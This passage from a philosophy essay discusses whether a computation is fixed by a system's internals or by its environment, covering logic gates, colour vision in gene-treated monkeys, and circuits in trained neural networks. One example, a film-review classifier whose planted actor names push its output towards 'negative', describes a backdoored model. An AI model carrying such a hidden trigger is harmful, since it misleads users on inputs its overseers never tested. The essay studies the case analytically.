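Shagrir's full device has a second gate that receives the same two inputs. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. When low and middle count as 0, the two gates together add two binary digits. The first gate acts as an AND gate and supplies the carry, so 1 + 1 gives 10, which is two in binary. When middle and high count as 1, both gates are OR gates, and the same inputs give 11.

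A different ambiguity arises even with only two voltages. A gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, but an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* separates the problem of which physical states to group together from the problem of what the groups stand for.

That essay uses the problem of what the groups stand for against Egan. A robot's hand might have pressure sensors on its left and right, connected to a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high. If high voltage stands for pressure, the output shows whether there is pressure on either side, so OR explains what the robot does. If low voltage stands for pressure, the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides, so AND explains it. Egan counts the mathematical function as part of the theory itself. But if nothing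 inside the gate determines whether it computes AND or OR, that choice looks as much like a gloss as the choice between "edge" and "shadow".

### Why the surroundings might choose

Shagrir accepts that the three-range gate has both structures, but claims that scientists classify systems, and have to classify them, by the one structure that underlies the task they are studying.

Suppose Mary and Paul work out depth from their two eyes' images in the same way, but one of Mary's neurons has three distinguishable levels of activity where Paul's has two. Mary's visual system then has structure that Paul's lacks. If every structure counted, the two would perform different computations, and since no two brains are physically alike, a theory of vision might never cover more than one person.

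So the task has to pick out the structure, and Shagrir thinks the task depends on what the system's states stand for. Suppose a neuron's activity varies between 0 and 10 millivolts, and is below 5 whenever there is a green object and above 5 whenever there is a red one. The relevant division is then the one at 5, not a possible one at 2.5. Replacing green and red with round and rectangular would make no difference, because only the way the objects fall into classes matters. On this view, the visex and the audex from Davies's example perform the same computation if and only if depths and sounds sort their states in the same way.

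One could object that the gate computes a single function over three values, and that AND and OR are just two ways of summarising it. Shagrir replies that scientists would still classify the gate by its task. The objection also wouldn't apply to a device whose voltages implemented one structure while the temperatures of the same gates implemented another, with no deeper function behind both.

Harbecke and Shagrir, in *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations*, add some reasons for not counting every structure as a computation. We say that a cashier adds, not that the cashier also performs every other calculation the same brain activity could implement. Also, if every structure counted, ordinary objects would be computers. A tap with two inlets would be an OR gate, because water comes out if it enters through either one.

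They also argue against a compromise defended by the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, that we need to look only at a system's immediate inputs and outputs, such as the sense organs and muscles. Their example is a marshaller who directs aircraft. The marshaller hears a beep in one ear, both or neither, and raises one arm, both or neither. At an airport, pilots move forward only if both arms are up, so the marshaller computes AND. On an aircraft carrier, helicopter pilots take off again if either arm is up, so the marshaller computes OR. The beeps and arm movements are the same in both places.

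This example is less convincing than the gate. The marshaller raises one arm for each beep in both places, but the pilots treat one raised arm like none at the airport and like two on the carrier. We could say that the marshaller and the pilots together compute AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, without supposing that anything different happens in the marshaller's head.

In Harbecke and Shagrir's other example, someone moves a retina into a heat detector, which uses it only to pass on small amounts of heat. They conclude that the retina no longer computes anything, even if the same light enters it and the same electrical signals leave. Egan would say that it still computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian. Both sides would predict the same signals, so they disagree only about whether a computation has to be useful to the larger system.

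### The internalist replies

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, agrees that nothing inside the gate makes it an AND gate or an OR gate, but thinks that its table of voltages is enough to identify its computation, because the table distinguishes it from gates that behave differently. Whether to call it AND or OR is a separate question about logic, which the gate's surroundings may well settle.

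This reply makes it hard for two devices to count as performing the same computation. A simpler gate that distinguishes only voltages above and below 5 could replace the three-range gate in an adding machine without users noticing, but Dewhurst still has to say that the two gates perform different computations. Because any two devices differ physically in some way, it may follow that no two ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst calls this a serious issue and suggests either letting experts decide which physical differences matter or accepting the conclusion.

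Dimitri Coelho Mollo's version of internalism avoids some of this problem. According to Harbecke and Shagrir, it identifies a computation with a mapping from classes of input states to classes of output states, whatever the states are made of. A gate that divided its voltages at 3 and 6 would then compute the same thing as Shagrir's, and so would a hydraulic gate with three water levels. But the simpler gate would still count as different because it has two classes instead of three. Mary's visual system would also count as different if her extra level of activity affected anything else in it. We could ignore differences that don't affect what the whole system is for, but then we would have to know what it is for, and it is hard to say what a visual system is for without mentioning anything outside it.

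Dewhurst has since moved further from the idea that a computation is simply a fact about a device. Coelho Mollo's *Against computational perspectivalism* counts a later version of Dewhurst's position among the views on which a computing system's nature depends on the perspective observers take when explaining it.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, uses the gate's own behaviour to decide how many digits it has. Two voltages count as the same digit if the device's outputs never depend on which of them it receives. The three-range gate gives one output for two low inputs and a different output for two middle ones, so it works with three digits, whatever the larger system does with them. Tucker's account also covers what the gate would do, so a gate that never receives a middle voltage still has three digits if it would respond differently to one.

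Tucker also explains why the larger system can seem to change what the gate computes. Suppose we connect the gate's output to a second component that only distinguishes voltages above 5 from those below it. The combined device is an AND gate, although one of its parts works with three digits. If the second component divides at 2.5 instead, the combined device is an OR gate. The three-range gate does the same thing in both cases, and the difference comes from the second component. This seems right, and it explains the marshaller too. But the explanation works only if a further component divides the outputs into groups, so it can't apply to a system's last output.

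### The same ambiguity inside a neural network

When we know a neural network's weights, the parameters that set the strength of its connections, we can see which of these choices they settle. Suppose one unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2, so like Shagrir's gate it has a middle value for mixed inputs. If a later unit becomes active when this sum is above 1.5, the two units together form an AND gate. If it becomes active when the sum is above 0.5, they form an OR gate. These thresholds are parameters of the network. A network can contain both kinds of later unit, in which case the first unit contributes to both an AND and an OR, and we don't need to decide which gate it really belongs to.

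The weights determine less about what the first unit computes if we consider that unit alone, because the rest of the network is then part of its surroundings. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's addition neurons produce a sum that later layers turn into either a number or the name of a month. Anyone describing what a circuit computes should therefore say whether the description includes the components that use the circuit's output.

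Someone outside the network has to choose how to group its final outputs. If a classifier gives a picture a score of 0.7 for "cow", a photo library that displays everything scoring above 0.5 will treat the picture as a cow, while an alarm that sounds only above 0.9 won't.

It is harder for the weights to settle what the groups stand for, even in the small transformer that adds modulo 113. Its inputs are 113 tokens, and nothing in the weights makes the token that researchers call 5 stand for the number five. Suppose we relabel each token n with the remainder that 4ⁿ leaves after division by 227. These remainders repeat only after 113 steps, so every token gets a different label. Tokens 2 and 3 become 16 and 64, and the network's answer to 2 + 3, token 5, becomes 116. But 16 × 64 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 116 after division by 227. In general,

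4ᵃ × 4ᵇ = 4ᵃ⁺ᵇ

so with the new labels the network multiplies modulo 227 instead of adding modulo 113, and it gets every answer right.

This supports both sides. The network combines rotations under either set of labels, so the weights fix a structure, as the internalists claim. But to call that structure addition, we also need to know that the researchers used the tokens to stand for the numbers 0 to 112 in the ordinary way. Whether the network adds modulo 113 therefore depends slightly on something outside it. This doesn't cause problems in practice, because changing how often each sum occurs doesn't change what the tokens stand for.

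The same point limits what Shagrir's argument implies for the cow circuit. Suppose the circuit's output stood for cows in environment A, where cows and grass usually appear together, and for grass in environment B, where they are unrelated. The circuit would still sort pictures into the same two classes. By Shagrir's rule, a change in what the states stand for affects the computation only if it changes the sorting, so the circuit would perform the same computation in both environments.

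### A component that starts to matter

Richmond (2024), in *Computational Externalism*, argues for externalism without relying on what a system's states stand for. A brain contains an enormous number of causal connections, and a computational description includes only some of them. Richmond argues that the environment helps determine which ones to include. The environment would then affect a circuit's computational structure as well as its label.

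Richmond introduces the idea with an invented visual network. Input unit A responds to light of about 400 nanometres, and input unit B responds to infrared light of about 900 nanometres. A excites an output unit and B inhibits it. The output unit fires if its total input is above zero. A cornea in front of both input units blocks all infrared light, so B is never active. The output unit therefore seems to compute a simple threshold on A alone, written f(A).

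Then the cornea changes and lets infrared through. The output unit now computes

f(A/2 − B)

which means that it fires when A/2 − B is above zero. If A is 0.8 and B is 0, the total is 0.4 and the unit fires. If A is still 0.8 but B is 0.6, the total is −0.2 and the unit stays silent, although f(A) predicts that it will fire. Its connections and their strengths are the same as before. Richmond's description of its computation has gained a term because of a change somewhere else.

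Richmond draws the evidence from colour vision rather than from this network, because no science studies the network and so no scientific practice shows which description of it is right.

### Monkeys with a third cone pigment

Cones are the light-sensitive cells we use to see colour. Most people have three types, S, M and L, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. To distinguish a change in colour from a change in brightness, the visual system has to compare the signals from different types, for instance by subtracting M from L. An animal that compares two types in this way is a dichromat and can match any colour it sees by mixing two suitable lights, whereas a trichromat needs three.

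Male squirrel monkeys are dichromats because the genes for the medium- and long-wavelength pigments are on the X chromosome, and males have only one copy of it. Females with two different versions of the gene are trichromats. In 2009, Mancuso and colleagues injected a virus carrying the gene for a missing pigment into the retinas of adult males. According to Richmond, the monkeys became trichromats shortly after a significant number of their cones began producing the new pigment. In an earlier experiment, mice that Jacobs and colleagues had bred with an additional pigment could distinguish colours that other mice could not.

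The mice's brains may have rewired themselves to use the new signals, since the mice grew up with the extra pigment and their visual systems had time to adapt. Rewiring is less likely in the monkeys, which were adults, well past the period when the visual system changes most easily, and gained their new ability almost as soon as the pigment appeared. Neitz and Neitz, whose review Richmond quotes, concluded that "no rewiring or new circuitry" accompanied the monkeys' red-green vision. Richmond adds that many women have four or five types of cone without any clear sign of four- or five-dimensional colour vision. If the visual system could rewire itself for a third type, we would need to explain why it doesn't do so for a fourth.

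Existing circuits could have used the new cones without changing. In many retinal circuits, a cone in the centre excites a cell and the surrounding cones inhibit it. If all of them are M cones, the cell responds when the centre is brighter than its surroundings, which helps the animal to see shapes. In uniform light the excitation and inhibition cancel out. Now suppose that the centre cone and half of the surrounding ones acquire the L pigment. In uniform light, the cell's total input is

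L − (L + M)/2 = (L − M)/2

The cell now responds to colour even where there is no shape to see. Chang and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind. Others think the circuits already served colour vision by comparing M with S, and the new cones split this comparison into two, M − (S + L) and L − (S + M). The connections stay the same on both accounts, but the scientists describe the computation differently.

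### Did the monkeys gain a new dimension of colour?

Richmond's argument holds only if these monkeys gained a new dimension of colour vision and nothing relevant changed except their cones. Other researchers doubt both claims.

*Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* argues that the treatment changed how much light the cones absorbed, but that there was no evidence the brain interpreted their signals differently. The brain may have kept treating the altered cones as green cones that responded unusually well to long wavelengths. Cornelissen and Brenner suggested training the monkeys to tell red discs from green ones, and their simulations indicated that replacing the pigment in some cones wouldn't enable the monkeys to do this. Even a monkey that passed the test might have done so by comparing how a disc looked through treated and untreated parts of the retina.

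*Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* is more favourable. It accepts that the treatment let the monkeys make trichromatic distinctions, but notes that better discrimination doesn't necessarily mean they perceived a new dimension of colour. *Plasticity in perception* also accepts the improvement, but says it is uncertain whether the monkeys used existing pathways or recalibrated them.

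Richmond raises the doubts about perception mainly for the mice and thinks they are less plausible for the monkeys. But the criticism in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* is directly about the monkeys. The behavioural improvement is well supported. The claims about a new dimension and unchanged circuits are reasonable interpretations, but the experiment didn't prove them. If the monkeys' circuits recalibrated themselves, an internalist could explain the new computation by a change inside the brain.

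Even if both claims are true, an internalist can say that the cells always computed the difference between the centre and the surround. This description fits the cells before and after the injection, and it predicts the change, because the same subtraction gives a different result when the cones have new pigments. Richmond replies that scientists use the description L − M for the treated monkeys and leave out the spatial details, and that nobody describes an untreated monkey as subtracting M from M. This is good evidence of how vision scientists use the word "computation", but weaker evidence that the older description was wrong or left out anything we would need to predict the cells' responses.

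### Two definitions of externalism

The injection changed the monkeys' eyes but not their surroundings, so they may seem like strange evidence that computation depends on the environment. Richmond answers that internalism has two definitions, and the argument concerns only one of them.

Tucker's *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an earlier version of the paper on miscomputation, defines internalism as the view that physically identical systems always perform the same computation. The monkey results can't refute this kind of internalism, because a treated monkey and an untreated one aren't physically identical.

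By the other definition, internalism means that we can say what determines a system's computation without mentioning its environment. Richmond thinks the monkeys do cast doubt on this. A new pigment isn't always enough to change the computation, because it may be too similar to an old one or may feed into a circuit that tracks day and night. A new pattern of brain activity isn't enough either, because closing our eyes also produces one. To explain why this pigment mattered, we have to mention the kinds of light the animal can now tell apart. Richmond claims to have shown only that the likely internal explanations fail, not that none is possible.

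An externalist also has to decide which environments count. What Richmond calls Narrow Externalism includes only the current one. Broad Externalism includes every environment that the system might occupy or that scientists are interested in, and gives the current one no special status.

Both views apply to the invented visual network if we treat the cornea as part of the surroundings of the units behind it. According to Narrow Externalism, the output unit computed f(A) until the cornea changed, and f(A/2 − B) afterwards. According to Broad Externalism, it computed f(A/2 − B) all along, provided we were interested in environments where infrared light reaches B.

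Richmond considers Broad Externalism more plausible, because neuroscientists want one theory that predicts a brain's response to any stimulus rather than a new theory for each setting. But on this view, a system's computation never changes when it moves to a new environment, and physical duplicates always perform the same computation as long as the same environments are of interest for both. Broad Externalism is therefore internalist by the definition based on duplicates and externalist by the one based on explanation. Richmond sees this as a reason to reject the definition based on duplicates, since it makes a view internalist even when the environment is central to it.

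For a circuit with fixed weights, the choice between Narrow and Broad matters more than the choice between definitions. A Broad externalist and an internalist both say the cow circuit computes the same function in all three environments. They can still disagree about a component that no environment of interest would activate. The internalist includes it because it is part of the network, while the Broad externalist leaves it out.

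### What Richmond concludes for AI

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, yet they often can't explain what the network does. Richmond suggests this is partly because its computational structure isn't in the weights alone. To find that structure, researchers would also have to study the training data, the test data and the data the network will process in use. These data would help determine both which parts of the network belong in an explanation and how well the network will perform.

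If so, examining a language model's activations would not be enough to show that it uses an internal model of the world. The structure in those activations would also have to be related in the right way to the model's tasks and to the environment in which it performs them. Richmond limits these conclusions to the kind of computation neuroscientists look for, which is more abstract than a complete list of connections. Richmond says the conclusions apply to AI only if AI researchers can use a similar notion of computation.

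The practical advice is sound, and an internalist could accept most of it. To find out which of a network's components affect its answers to ordinary questions, we have to know what ordinary questions are like. The stronger claim, that the data help make a component part of the computation, depends on how we treat components that the data never activate.

### Was the silent component computing all along?

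The simplest internalist reply to Richmond is that the output unit always computed f(A/2 − B). While the cornea blocked infrared, B was 0, so the rule reduced to f(A/2). This is the same as f(A), because A/2 is above zero exactly when A is. One function covers both situations, so we don't need to suppose that the computation changed. This reply is strong when we know all the weights, as we do here, because someone who had read the weight on B could have predicted the effect of the new cornea.

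One problem with this reply is that the standard experiments can't confirm it in the original environment. B is always at zero there, so ablating it, replacing its activity with its average, or patching in its activity from another run only replaces zero with zero. Every method that measures a component's effect over a dataset therefore gives B an importance of exactly 0. To discover its role, researchers have to study the weights or make B active themselves.

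Another problem for the internalist is how the weight on B got its value. When a network learns by the usual method, each training example changes a weight in proportion to the activity that passes along that connection. If B is always 0, the data never change its weight, which keeps its random starting value unless some general rule shrinks all the weights. If we trained ten copies of the network behind the cornea, they might all learn the same response to A but end up with ten different weights on B. The internalist has to say that they compute ten different functions, although they agree on every input that any of them has received. This is mathematically correct, and the differences would appear as soon as infrared got through. But saying that the copies had learned ten different computations would be misleading, since nothing they learned concerned B.

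The fuller function also gets longer as networks get larger. It has one extra term in the invented network, but in a real one it includes every component that could affect the output for any possible input, which may be nearly all of them. The indirect-object circuit contains only the 26 attention heads that mattered on the researchers' sentences. An internalist who insists on the fuller function can't call those 26 heads the whole mechanism, even if they reproduce the model's behaviour on every sentence in the dataset. In this respect, researchers' definition of a circuit is closer to Richmond's externalism than to internalism, because a component belongs to a circuit only if it matters on the chosen inputs.

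But leaving out silent parts also causes a problem. When researchers isolated the indirect-object circuit, they cut ten connections that turned out to matter once the receiver's name occurred twice, although the connections' weights had not changed. It is more natural to say that the first account was incomplete, though a Narrow externalist could say that the model performed one computation on the old sentences and another on the new ones.

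The film-review classifier is an even better example. The attention heads that push its answer towards "negative" when a certain actor's name appears had almost no effect on accuracy for reviews without the planted names. Researchers who studied only such reviews would have left those heads out of the mechanism for judging sentiment. According to Narrow Externalism, they would have been right to do so until someone submitted a review that mentioned the actor. That is a poor result for anyone who wants to use a description of the mechanism to anticipate problems with reviews that mention him or her. Under both Broad Externalism and internalism, the heads are part of the mechanism if reviews with the name are among the environments of interest.

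Brains can also contain pathways that carry no signals until something changes elsewhere. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* describes four children aged 10 to 15 whose cones had not worked properly since birth. After gene therapy, which the researchers describe as activating dormant pathways, two of the children showed strong evidence of new cone signals in the visual cortex. It is hard to know beforehand what such a pathway will do once active, but in a neural network we can activate the component and calculate the result.

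Such a calculation covers only the inputs we think to try. Researchers ran the network that adds modulo 113 on all 12,769 possible pairs, so no untested pair could activate a silent component, and the internalist's full function was available without extra work. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 2.5 billion two-token inputs. Its weights determine an output for each, but any function short enough for a person to use will leave out some components. Researchers can still make such a function accurate by stating when it applies. For example, the claim that the invented output unit "fires whenever A is active" is false, but adding "as long as B is silent" makes it true behind either cornea. Knowing the weights doesn't settle which environments a claim about a circuit may fairly cover.

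## Is a circuit that fails in a new environment making an error?

In environment C, 95 per cent of the invented cow network's answers are wrong, although its circuit still outputs "cow" when there is grass. Saying that the circuit is making an error assumes it was meant to do something else. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze has gone wrong because it has a purpose, but a puddle has no purpose, so it hasn't gone wrong when it freezes overnight.

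We can't learn what the circuit is for just by looking at what triggers it. Both cows on grass and empty fields trigger it, so if its output stood for whatever causes it, the output would mean "cow on grass or empty field" and would always be true. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that it affects neural networks too, because a correlation between an activation and some feature of the world can't by itself show that the activation represents that feature. Many philosophers have looked to biology for a standard that determines what something represents.

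### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. According to the selected-effects theory, whose best-known defenders are Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, which explains why animals have hearts now. The noise isn't a function because it didn't contribute to survival or reproduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Neander defines an organ's function as whatever organs of its type did that made the ancestors fitter and so led natural selection to favour the genes that produce the organ.

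"Function" here means a purpose. The term "selected function" distinguishes it from the mapping from inputs to outputs that a circuit computes.

An organ's selected function depends on its history, so an organ can have a function that it is unable to perform. A diseased heart that has stopped pumping is still for pumping, so we can say that it has failed. Some versions of the theory count only recent selection, because penguins' flippers aren't for flying even though natural selection once favoured their ancestors' forelimbs for that.

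Natural selection works through reproduction, and the parts of a brain or a neural network don't reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a part can still have a function if it did something that caused it to survive in place of its competitors. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten with both eyes covered keeps its neurons that respond to both. The connections from the open eye must have displaced the others, and Garson concludes that carrying that eye's signals has become the function of the surviving connections.

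### Does training select?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, extend this idea to language models. Training measures a network's mistakes with a single number, the loss, and changes the weights to reduce it. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to last, so Goldstein and Levinstein identify an arrangement's function with its role in reducing the loss. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training moves the weights in a chosen direction, but they don't think this matters, because evolution and training both establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) also describes training as a strongly directed kind of selection that acts on a network's random starting weights.

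A more serious difference is that ordinary training adjusts a single network instead of selecting among several. Garson's theory requires a population whose members affect each other's chances of survival. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't their function, because one rock's survival doesn't normally depend on the others. Garson also thinks brain connections don't gain a new function merely by strengthening when the neurons they connect are active together.

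Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that adaptation doesn't require a population. One example, adapted from the biologist Richard Dawkins, is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone spins the wheels at random, one after another, and leaves each alone once it shows the right letter. At one spin per second, it takes about ten minutes to spell out the target phrase, whereas spinning all the wheels again every second would take about 10²⁵ years. The quick method needs only one lock, not a population of them. Arthur counts neural networks as another example of this process.

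There is also some competition between circuits inside a network. Once a grass circuit has removed most of the error, a cow detector has little left to remove, so training does less to build one. Developers who train several versions of a network and keep the best are also literally selecting among them. The comparison with selection therefore seems good enough here, since a trained circuit exists because of how its outputs affected the loss. Landau and Keren point to a theory by Nicholas Shea that doesn't need a close comparison with evolution, because it allows functions to come from design and from learning that makes successful behaviour stable.

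Some parts of a trained network have no selected function. In Richmond's invented visual network, for example, the weight on the silent infrared unit never affected the loss. When infrared first gets through and changes the output, the weight is neither performing a function nor failing to perform one.

### Flies and small dark moving things

The frog in Egan's example snaps at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches an insect. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) discusses a case where the frog swallows a lead pellet that someone throws past it. If the state in the frog's visual system means "fly", it is false, but if it means "small dark moving thing", it is true, because the pellet is one.

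Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether the frog's neural signal means "fly" or "small, dark flying thing". *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains the objection by supposing that all flies, and only flies, are small, dark flying things. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful to the frog as snapping at small, dark flying things. The usual reply is that pumping and thumping also always went together in hearts, but only pumping helped, so only pumping explains why hearts spread.

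This reply doesn't settle which of the two descriptions of the frog is right, because both properties helped the frog. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it got its food by detecting small, dark, moving things, and it benefited because they were nutritious. Millikan holds that the state of the frog's visual system means "frog food", because that is what had to be there for the snap to feed the frog. Neander holds that it means roughly "something small, dark and moving", because the visual system has never been sensitive to nutrition and so can't have been selected for responding to it. Snapping at the pellet is therefore an error on Millikan's view but not on Neander's. Neander's view still allows for error, for example when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand.

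The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that is even closer to a learned shortcut. Some colour-blind creatures called kimu acquire a mutation that gives them a distinctive brain state when they see red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Neander's and Millikan's theories both predict that the kimu would go straight to a red flag planted among the snorf. According to Neander's theory, they would have seen red correctly, but according to Millikan's, the state means that there are fewer snorf in that direction, so it would be false.

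### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett's main example is an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into that state. The machine is a quarter detector, rather than a detector of quarters and discs, because its designers, owners and users want it to accept quarters, not because of anything inside it.

Now someone moves the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as US quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The machine still accepts the same objects, but accepting a quarter-balboa, a mistake in the United States, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake.

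Dennett doesn't think moving the machine to Panama is enough to change the standard for what it does correctly. If the owner of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, then the machine is correct to accept even the first one. If it arrived by accident, accepting a quarter-balboa means nothing until somebody notices that the machine is useful and starts using it. Dennett says the same about frogs and people, with natural selection in place of the franchise owner. When the evidence supports two accounts of what something is for, he thinks there is no deeper fact about which is right.

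In most distribution shifts, unlike the move to Panama, the purpose stays the same. The franchise owner wanted a machine for a different coin, but someone who runs the cow network on pictures from C still wants to know whether they show cows. If the network outputs "cow" for a picture of an empty field, it is wrong by the same standard as before. That output would be correct for a farmer who bought the network to find pasture.

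### If the proxy was never wrong in training

Suppose the training set had grass in every picture with a cow and in no others. The labels for "cow" would then be the same as the labels for "grass". If one team trained a network to find cows and another trained an identical copy to find grass, using the same pictures in the same order, both networks would end up with the same weights, because the loss depends on how the network's answers compare with the labels. The networks' histories would differ only in what the teams wanted and how they chose their labels.

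So the loss gives us no reason to call either detecting cows or detecting grass the circuit's selected function. Neander's approach favours grass, because the circuit isn't sensitive to cows. Millikan's approach could favour cows for the first team's network, but only if we count the people who looked for cows when they wrote the labels. If we leave those people out and don't accept Neander's reasoning, it is indeterminate whether the circuit makes an error when it is first shown an empty field.

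Gender and profession always matched in the biographies that Marks and colleagues used to train a classifier, so the training data did not determine which of the two it was meant to identify. Its task was to identify professions only in the sense that the researchers said so.

The indirect-object circuit is a different case, because the researchers' templates weren't its training data. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, and its training loss measured only how well it predicted the next token. If the circuit's 26 attention heads have a selected function, it is to help with that prediction, perhaps by raising the score of the right name. Researchers introduced the label "indirect object" later, and their choice of sentences to study can't change what training had already selected the heads for.

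### If the proxy was wrong one time in twenty

In environment A, where cows and grass usually go together, the exceptions raised the loss, yet training still produced the grass circuit. To see how, take the 500 pictures with grass, of which 475 show a cow. Suppose the network gives all of them the same probability q of containing a cow. The usual loss for a picture is −log q if there is a cow and −log(1 − q) if there isn't. Training then pushes the network's score for "cow" up by an amount proportional to 1 − q for each picture with a cow, and down by an amount proportional to q for each picture without one. These pushes balance when

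475(1 − q) = 25q

which gives q = 0.95. At that point, each exception pushes 19 times as hard as each ordinary picture, but there are 19 times as many ordinary pictures. The response to grass is therefore stable. The exceptions still favour any component that can tell cows from empty fields, but if none develops before training ends, the network keeps relying on grass.

One can argue that this circuit was for detecting cows. Answering "cow" to grass reduced the loss only when a cow was there, and increased it on the 25 empty fields. The circuit lasted because grass usually came with a cow, and the empty fields show that the response was useful because of the cows rather than the grass. Millikan's theory allows for such exceptions, since it requires only that a state matched the world often enough to help. By this standard, the circuit was already making errors on empty fields during training,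 and moving to C makes the same kind of error common.

There are also good arguments for "grass". Neander's reasoning doesn't depend on how often cows and grass appear together, because training can't favour a circuit for a sensitivity it doesn't have. Fred Dretske's theory also gives "grass", because it holds that a state represents what it acquired the function of indicating during learning. A state indicates something only if it guarantees that thing's presence in the conditions where the learning took place. In A, the output "cow" guarantees grass but makes a cow only 95 per cent likely. The exceptions therefore rule out "cow" in Dretske's theory, although they support it in Millikan's. Without them, the output would have indicated both cows and grass.

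Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a sharp line between learning and later use, and questioned whether one exists. Neural networks do have something like this line, because developers stop training and keep the weights fixed. Dretske's theory may therefore suit networks better than animals in this respect, although developers often resume training on new data.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we ask about the network and the circuit separately. The network makes an error when it answers "cow" for an empty field of grass, because training compared its final answers with labels for cows. The circuit contributed to the network's success by responding to grass, and it still responds to grass, so it isn't malfunctioning the way a diseased heart is. It would be malfunctioning if heavy image noise stopped it from responding to grass.

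### What the designers wanted

Garson's theory is meant to cover biological functions, not artefacts. For artefacts, the coin machine suggests that standards have a simpler source, the purposes of the people who make and use them. People collected the pictures, wrote the labels and used the network because they wanted to find cows. That purpose is enough to make the network a cow detector, though a bad one, even if every cow in training stood on grass. This also means that the two teams' networks have different purposes, even though the networks are identical.

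This is harder to apply to circuits. An engineer designs the sensor in a coin machine to do a particular job, but nobody designs the circuits in a trained network. Even if a circuit inherits from the network the job of helping to find cows, in A it does that job by responding to grass, so having the job doesn't show that the circuit itself was supposed to detect cows.

Developers can also train a network to do something they don't want. When Tülu 3 denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it makes an error by its developers' standard. But in the examples that taught it to reject false assumptions, questions of that form always had a false premise, so none of those examples taught it to accept a true one.

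### Could the circuit be wrong about cows?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set three conditions for saying that a state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property.

Their example is a network that looks at two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both differ. One part of the network registers whether the objects in a pair are the same. Suppose one particular mismatched pair puts this part into its "same" state, and the network gives the wrong answer. We can call that answer an error only if we have a reason to prefer a simpler algorithm that leaves out this exception. It seems natural to do so and say that the part misrepresented the pair, but an algorithm that includes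 the exception would fit the network perfectly.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, so that the simpler algorithm is an ideal the network moves towards. Or the simpler algorithm might be more useful for prediction.

Simplicity gives us a reason to say that a model makes errors in arithmetic. "Adds whole numbers up to 300" is much shorter than a rule that lists the roughly 2,700 pairs Llama3-8B would get wrong at its measured accuracy, so it is reasonable to say that the model misrepresents the sum when it gets one of them wrong. The same argument doesn't work for the claim that the cow circuit misrepresents empty fields as cows, because "outputs 'cow' when there is grass" is about as simple as "detects cows" and correctly describes the circuit's output for every picture.

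Correction gives better support, but only in some circumstances. During training in A, only the exceptions pushed the weights towards distinguishing cows from grass. Once the weights are fixed, wrong answers no longer change the network unless developers collect users' complaints and retrain it. Other parts of a network don't necessarily correct a shortcut either. In the film-review model, some components could judge the reviews quite well, but the heads that responded to actors' names overrode them.

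The circuit also fails the condition about information for representing cows in B, where its output carries no information about them, compared with about 0.71 bits in A. The case that it represents grass is stronger, because its output carries information about grass in all three environments and the network uses that information to answer. Researchers could also make the circuit misrepresent grass by patching in its activity from a picture of a field while the network processes a picture of a beach. Geiger and colleagues use this kind of intervention to show that a state can misrepresent something.

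In a real circuit, a green carpet might have the same effect without any intervention. Whether that would be an error depends on whether the circuit represents grass or only a pattern of green pixels. This is another version of the frog problem. On Neander's theory, the circuit represents grass if training favoured the response to green pixels because it was a means of responding to grass, and not the other way round. In that case, the circuit itself would be making an error when it responded to the carpet, whereas "cow" in response to an empty field is an error only by the standard of the labels or of the people who wanted to find cows.

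## Was the task description ever warranted?

The cow network's answers about empty fields are errors by the standard of its labels, but that doesn't tell us whether anyone should have said that its circuit detects cows. We can ask whether that description was true in environment A, where cows usually stand on grass, and separately whether it was warranted, meaning that the evidence was good enough to support it. Someone who guesses from one picture that a circuit detects cows may be right, but the guess isn't warranted. A careful team's description would be warranted but false if they tested a circuit on cows against every background they could think of and never noticed that it responds to ear tags.

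### How far the evidence reached

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks how far a claim about a system's abilities may go beyond what researchers have established. One example uses invented devices that may have any of four features: a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge. Under one rule, a device belongs to a category if it has a trigger and a charge. A second rule also accepts a gate in place of the trigger. The rules disagree only about devices with a gate and a charge but no trigger, which account for 2 of the 16 possible combinations of features.

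Wu uses the example to study learning, but it also shows that a true description of a system can be no better warranted than a false one. Suppose we know that a system follows one of these two rules, and it classifies the other 14 combinations correctly. Only one of the rules describes the system correctly, but the tests support both equally, and repeating them wouldn't change that.

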